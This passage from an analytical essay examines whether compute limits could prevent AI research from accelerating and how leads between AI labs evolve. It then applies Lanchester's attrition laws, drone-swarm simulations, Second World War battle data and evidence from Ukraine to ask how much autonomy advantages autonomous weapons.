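Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in research, known as the elasticity of substitution. They used figures from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending as prices changed. If the elasticity is above one, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below one, the shortage eventually stops extra labour from helping.

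Their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers, 2.58 and −0.10. The second value is impossible in theory, but it is too close to zero to distinguish from it. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The versions differ in what researchers buy. In the first, they buy raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if computing power can easily replace labour. In the second, they buy experiments at the scale of the latest models. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Companies that spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as the price rose apparently had no good substitute. The same shift in spending therefore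 supports either conclusion.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, which biases the second version towards finding that companies can't do without them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

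Sustaining the acceleration depends in practice on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run begins and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. But some ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. Researchers in the 2010s might well have passed it over if they had only had small computers.

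That example also suggests that past estimates of r are too high for a world with fixed computing power, since some of the progress attributed to algorithms depended on bigger computers. As a partial answer, Cunningham and colleagues say that researchers may have invented algorithms for large computers because they expected to have them, and that with a fixed supply they would look for different ones.

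A fixed supply of computers makes acceleration through software less likely than Tadepalli's 49 per cent suggests, though nobody can say by how much. In practice, the worldwide supply is still growing by about 3.3 times a year, and developers can spend their revenue on more computers. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still contribute to faster progress for years.

### What happens to a six-month lead

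Suppose a follower has the same staff, computers and methods as the leader but does everything six months later. It stays exactly six months behind whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the leader's advantage in AI quality changes. The table extends the earlier example, in which the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year.

| Total elasticity | Leader's advantage after its 1st doubling | After its 3rd | After its 10th |
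|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 29% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 1.2 | 43% | 60% | 216% |

A fixed delay therefore becomes a growing advantage under the same condition that makes acceleration self-sustaining. Below that threshold, the follower narrows the gap in capability but stays just as far behind in time. As with the gap equation, the early figures hardly differ between cases above and below the threshold.

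A fixed delay also matters more when outside inputs speed up progress, as in the model of Nelson and Phelps. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a six-month delay now means a gap of about 7 points. If progress became twice as fast for any reason, including more chips, the same delay would mean a gap of 14 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5.

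The six-month delay lengthens if the leader has more computing power or better agents than the follower will have at the same stage, and shortens if the leader's ideas leak through papers, departing staff or the products it sells.

Burtsev's model can show how such leaks affect the field as a whole. Suppose there are two similar laboratories, and one makes an improvement worth 10 units. In the next generation, the improvement yields 7 units of further progress in the same laboratory and 4 in the other. In a laboratory working alone, 10 units would become 7, then 4.9, but together the two turn 10 units into 11, then 12.1. The field accelerates because each laboratory's ideas come back to it through the other's work.

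But the leader's advantage fades, to 7 − 4 = 3 units after one generation and 0.9 after two. The next table shows how the outcome depends on how much each laboratory keeps and shares.

| Progress per unit, same laboratory | Progress per unit, other laboratory | Total gain per generation | Lead per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | shrinks by 30% | shrinks by 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | grows by 10% | shrinks by 70% |
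| 1.3 | 0.1 | grows by 40% | grows by 20% |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | grows by 70% | shrinks by 10% |

For two similar laboratories, the field amplifies improvements if the first two columns add up to more than one. The lead grows only if the first column exceeds the second by more than one, which is much harder to achieve. In the last row, each laboratory has a self-amplifying loop, but the leader still loses its advantage.

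Burtsev finds a similar contrast in simulations of larger networks. Among secretive laboratories, small differences in their internal loops gradually widen the gaps between them. AI goes from broadly human-level to far beyond it in 2.8 years in an open group and 6.1 years in a secretive one, even though the open group puts in 20 per cent less effort. Burtsev chose the strength of every link, so these times mean little, but the comparison shows that secrecy could protect a lead while slowing the field.

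Today's AI industry is probably closer to the open case. Open-weight models have stayed only months behind the best closed models, and the leading companies sell their strongest research tools to one another. If the estimate of 9 per cent a point is roughly right, the loop inside a single company is still too weak to increase that company's lead without outside help. Both could change if agents become more useful for research and developers keep their best models to themselves for longer.

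Even an accelerating lead would disappear if both developers eventually ran into the same limit, because the follower would get there about six months after the leader. The danger is what the leader can do before then. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that its rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action to prevent this.

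## Autonomous weapons and Lanchester's models of attrition

An army can widen a lead without further research. Each enemy weapon it destroys can no longer fire back, so the army loses fewer of its own and has more left to fire. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester put this idea into equations in 1916. They show when a small advantage from autonomy would decide a battle, though they have a poor record of matching real battles.

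### The square law

Two forces, A and B, fight without reinforcements. Every unit can see and hit any enemy unit. Each A unit destroys α enemy units an hour, and each B unit destroys β. The forces then shrink at the rates

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by 2αA gives the rate at which αA² changes, and multiplying the second by 2βB gives the rate for βB². Both come to −2αβAB. Since the two quantities fall equally fast, the difference between them never changes:

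αA² − βB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, if 1,000 units fight 800 equally effective ones to the end, the larger force wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 units left. It loses 400 and destroys 800.

Extra units add firepower and spread the enemy's fire over more targets, while better aim only adds firepower. A 20 per cent gain in effectiveness is therefore worth only about 9.5 per cent more units (√1.2 ≈ 1.095). For a force of 800 units to match a force of 1,000 on quality alone, each of its units would have to be 56 per cent more effective.

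### The linear law

Artillery firing into a wood where it can't see the enemy hits more soldiers when more of them are there. Losses then depend on the size of both forces:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Now αA − βB stays constant, which is the linear law. Extra units still fire more shots, but they also give the enemy more to hit, so they no longer protect one another. A 20 per cent gain in effectiveness is worth 20 per cent more units. The linear law also applies when units fight one-to-one duels, for instance in a narrow pass, because the larger force's extra units cannot fight until those in front fall.

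The table follows the battle of 1,000 against 800 under each law.

| Smaller force | Larger force, square law | Larger force, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 721 | 600 |
| 200 | 632 | 400 |
| 0 | 600 | 200 |

The larger force's proportional lead widens in both columns. But under the linear law, it always loses one unit for each enemy unit it destroys. Under the square law, its losses per enemy unit destroyed fall from 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 when 200 enemy units remain.

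For small leads, the square law is a version of the gap equation. The leader's extra growth, a, is α − β, and the feedback strength, f, is α + β. The catch-up rate is zero because neither side copies or rebuilds anything during the battle. If each unit on both sides destroys 0.1 enemy units an hour, a small lead doubles in about three and a half hours.

### Better drones or more drones

Autonomy can raise α by making each weapon faster or more accurate, or raise A by letting one operator control more weapons. In these equations, a slightly faster weapon destroys slightly more of the enemy's force, whereas in financial speed races only the first to act gets paid.

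Suppose 100 operators each fly one armed drone. A software upgrade that makes every drone 20 per cent more effective multiplies the force's strength by 1.2. An upgrade that instead lets the same people fly 120 drones multiplies it by 1.44 under the square law. Adding drones can make the force stronger even if each drone becomes less effective. If every operator flies two drones that are each half as effective as the original drones, the force is twice as strong under the square law but no stronger under the linear law.

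Several things can take away the extra value of numbers. If drones can't communicate, some attack the same target. If 100 drones that never miss choose at random among 100 targets, they destroy about 63, and 200 drones destroy only about 87. A shortage of visible targets has a similar effect, because surplus drones have nothing to attack. Where space is tight or weapons have a short range, only part of the larger force can fight at once, as in the duels.

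The square law also assumes that a weapon keeps firing until the enemy destroys it. Many attack drones explode on their target, so they are closer to ammunition. A thousand of them with a 15 per cent success rate hit 150 targets, and doubling either the number or the success rate doubles the hits. The square law might still describe a contest between the crews that launch them, since a surviving crew can attack again the next day.

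### Simulated swarms

Lanchester's equations leave out where units are, so every unit can fight from the first moment. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester’s laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026) adds their positions. In its model, a swarm flies along a line towards a target, past a fixed defence and a group of defending drones that turn and chase it, without shooting at either.

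When the defending drones could attack any number of times, the fixed defence alone let through about 55 per cent of the swarm, the drones alone about 10 per cent, and the two together under 6 per cent. The defending drones did better because they stayed within range for longer, while the swarm soon left the fixed defence behind. Randow and colleagues warn that this advantage comes from how they modelled the chase.

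They also tested defending drones that are used up as they destroy attackers. With unlimited range and no fixed defence, the battle follows the linear law. If one defending drone is lost for each attacker destroyed, equal forces wipe each other out, but adding a fixed defence of equal strength saves about 57 per cent of the defending drones. At realistic ranges, it can be better to intercept early, which gives more time to attack, or late, after the fixed defence has thinned the swarm.

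The version with reusable drones leaves out a main reason for sending a swarm, which is to overwhelm the defence. In its equations, the defence destroys the same share of attackers however many arrive. The model also has only one dimension, and its numbers don't come from real combat, so it is better for comparing types of defence than for predicting results.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated every drone separately in battles between two swarms. One swarm flew at a valuable target while the other tried to stop it, and each drone fired at its nearest enemy. The number of defenders needed rose in proportion to the number of attackers, but only with about the 0.6 power of the attackers' relative rate of fire. Lanchester's square law implies a power of 0.5 and his linear law a power of 1. In these simulations, firing 20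 per cent faster was therefore worth about 12 per cent more drones, fairly close to the 9.5 per cent that the square law implies.

Other details mattered more than the rate of fire. In one 40-against-40 battle with identical weapons, the attackers destroyed every defender because they swerved around the defenders, who flew straight at them. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times larger. An army whose weapons fell just short of the necessary range would gain far more from a small increase in range than either of Lanchester's laws suggests.

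Clark and colleagues also simulated underwater vehicles searching an area while some of them were lost. Without communication, the search needed roughly three times as many vehicles to cover 20 per cent of the area than with it, and about ten times as many to cover 80 per cent. In a third scenario, defenders chased scattering targets. Catching eight times as many targets took about four times as many defenders with a standard pursuit rule, but only about twice as many with optimised routes, though this last result is preliminary. Better coordination may therefore help more in large battles than in small ones.

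Clark and colleagues don't claim that their powers apply outside their own simulations, and another study shows how much such results depend on the modelling. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), one method of calculating losses implies that 21 defenders can stop 50 attackers, while two others imply that it takes about 52 and about 65. In the method that gives the low figure, destroyed drones still affect how the surviving ones fly, so destroyed defenders keep helping to herd the attackers.

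### Second World War battles

To test the laws on a real battle, historians need daily strengths and losses for both sides, which few armies recorded. The best match is the American invasion of the island of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent analysis in which the square law explains 99 per cent of the variation in the data. But the linear law explains 90 per cent, and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers instead of the enemy's, explains 94 per cent. The daily records cover only the American side.

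Lanchester's laws fit larger battles much worse. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the three laws fitted either battle well or consistently beat the others. *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) used data from ten days of fighting and favoured the linear law. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) included the whole campaign and the air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

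*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) found that in the 1943 battle of Kursk between the Soviet and German armies, the Soviet share of the losses tended to be highest on the days when the Soviet side had its largest advantage in numbers. The square law implies that it should have been lowest on those days. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses.

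Pincombe and colleagues also found that from the fourth day on, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in the battle. Lanchester's equations assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as much. Soviet losses did rise and fall with the amount of German fire multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, as the linear law would suggest if German strength were measured in bullets fired instead of soldiers.

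The laws did much better in a study that divided Kursk into four phases, such as attack and withdrawal. Each law then explained about 80 per cent of the variation in losses, according to Pincombe and colleagues, but so did the average losses in each phase. Losses depended more on what the armies were trying to do than on the daily balance of numbers.

Defenders of Lanchester could reply that he was thinking of aircraft. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, he didn't believe his equations applied to ground fighting. Drones that fight other drones may be closer to what he had in mind, and they don't take cover or hold their fire out of fear. But people still decide how many to launch and when, so the number an army owns may be as poor a guide as the number of soldiers was at Kursk.

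### Operators and guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on both effects of autonomy, though much of it comes from the armed forces themselves. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it has a strong reason to get more out of each operator. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that one Ukrainian unit has a single operator controlling five bomber drones. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar system for cargo drones in *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans the routes, and the drones fly themselves until the operator takes over for the last few minutes. One battalion's deliveries doubled within a month after it adopted the system, but the ministry doesn't report whether the battalion also received more drones or staff.

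If one pilot can fly five drones, the number of drones per soldier rises less than fivefold, because drones also need other staff. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, older military drones can need up to 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance and targeting crews. If a small drone needed four people, one of them a pilot, five drones would need 20 people, or 16 if they shared a pilot. The same staff could therefore operate only 25 per cent more drones, by the same logic as Amdahl's law. Under the square law, that would still make the force 56 per cent stronger, if it had the extra drones.

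The best-known figures on accuracy come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the think tank CSIS. Autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Ukrainian forces needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply an improvement of anywhere from 3.5 to 8 times. It also notes that precision was not very high and that the forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius".

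This is far larger than the autonomy premium for coding agents, but it is measured against drones that pilots lose control of when the enemy jams the radio link. A pilot can also avoid jamming by using a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these drones rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard. A person controls them throughout, so the premium for autonomy over the best supervised alternative must be smaller than the CSIS figures suggest. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

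Most of this autonomy is also narrow. The Kyiv Independent reports that in the usual system, the pilot selects a target on the screen and the drone keeps heading for it if the connection fails. The software has been fairly simple. CEPA, another think tank, says it has confused puddles with vehicles, so operators have to check its choices. LSE IDEAS (2026) cites an estimate that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill and adaptability. If that is roughly right, autonomy may help most by making less experienced pilots nearly as good as the best, as the AI assistant did for customer-support staff.

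Use of autonomous guidance is growing anyway. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described both sides as still racing to develop it. By August 2026, Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can finish a mission after losing contact with the operator, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

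### From one battle to a whole war

A lead that compounds during a battle may disappear over the following months, because both sides then have time to build factories and invent countermeasures, which they can't do during the battle.

Suppose two sides have 1,000 units each, and each loses and replaces 100 a week. One side gets autonomous guidance that makes its units 20 per cent more effective, but after eight weeks the other finds a countermeasure that cancels the gain. Under the square law, the first side then has about 1,070 units and the second about 820. Although neither side now has better technology, the gap of 250 grows by about 25 units in the next week and by more each week after that. Under the linear law, the gap is about 150 units when the countermeasure arrives, and it stays at that size.

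A temporary advantage therefore leaves a lead that keeps growing under the square law but stays fixed under the other law. The records from Kursk and the Ardennes give little reason to expect the square law to hold along a whole front. Even if it did, the weaker side in this example could stop the gap from growing by raising its production by 25 per cent.

Ukraine's drone production has changed by far more than that. Its companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million small piloted ones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. LSE IDEAS expects a total of seven million drones in 2026. Under Wright's law, making more drones should also make each one cheaper, but an enemy whose cumulative output grows just as fast gets the same saving.

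Learning can also feed back into strength. The Hudson Institute considers Ukraine's combat data unmatched for training autonomous systems. The Reset's *Drone Wars* describes how Ukraine rewards successful units with points they can exchange for more drones. This helps the best units grow, but it strengthens the whole army only if they use the drones better than other units would have.

The enemy also learns. The analyst Bob Tollast writes in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025) that Ukraine's small drone units were very effective while Russia had no advanced drone force, but that Russia has since worked very hard to learn from them. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that Russia has set up its own drone branch and plans for it to have 165,000 personnel by the end of 2026. A RUSI report summarised by Unmanned Airspace calls Russia's defences against drones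 the most formidable in the world, and warns that armies that rely too heavily on drones play to that strength.

Countermeasures also arrive quickly. Radio jamming led to drones controlled through cables, and both sides have looked for ways to stop those. Autonomous guidance makes jamming less useful, and one response is to set up decoys, which LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses. Ukraine's military expects battlefield technology to keep changing every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. In the gap equation, the catch-up rate for any single invention is therefore high, but a side can stay ahead by inventing faster, much as trading firms did by buying faster links.

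Ukraine's long-range strikes are the clearest sign of one advantage producing another. The analyst Justin Bronk explains in RUSI's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026) that the strikes forced Russia to move air defences away from the front, which made more mid-range attacks possible. Russia can copy a guidance program within months, but it may need much longer to replace air-defence systems and trained crews. The advantage from a brief lead in autonomy is therefore most likely to last if the leader uses that lead to destroy things the enemy can't quickly replace.
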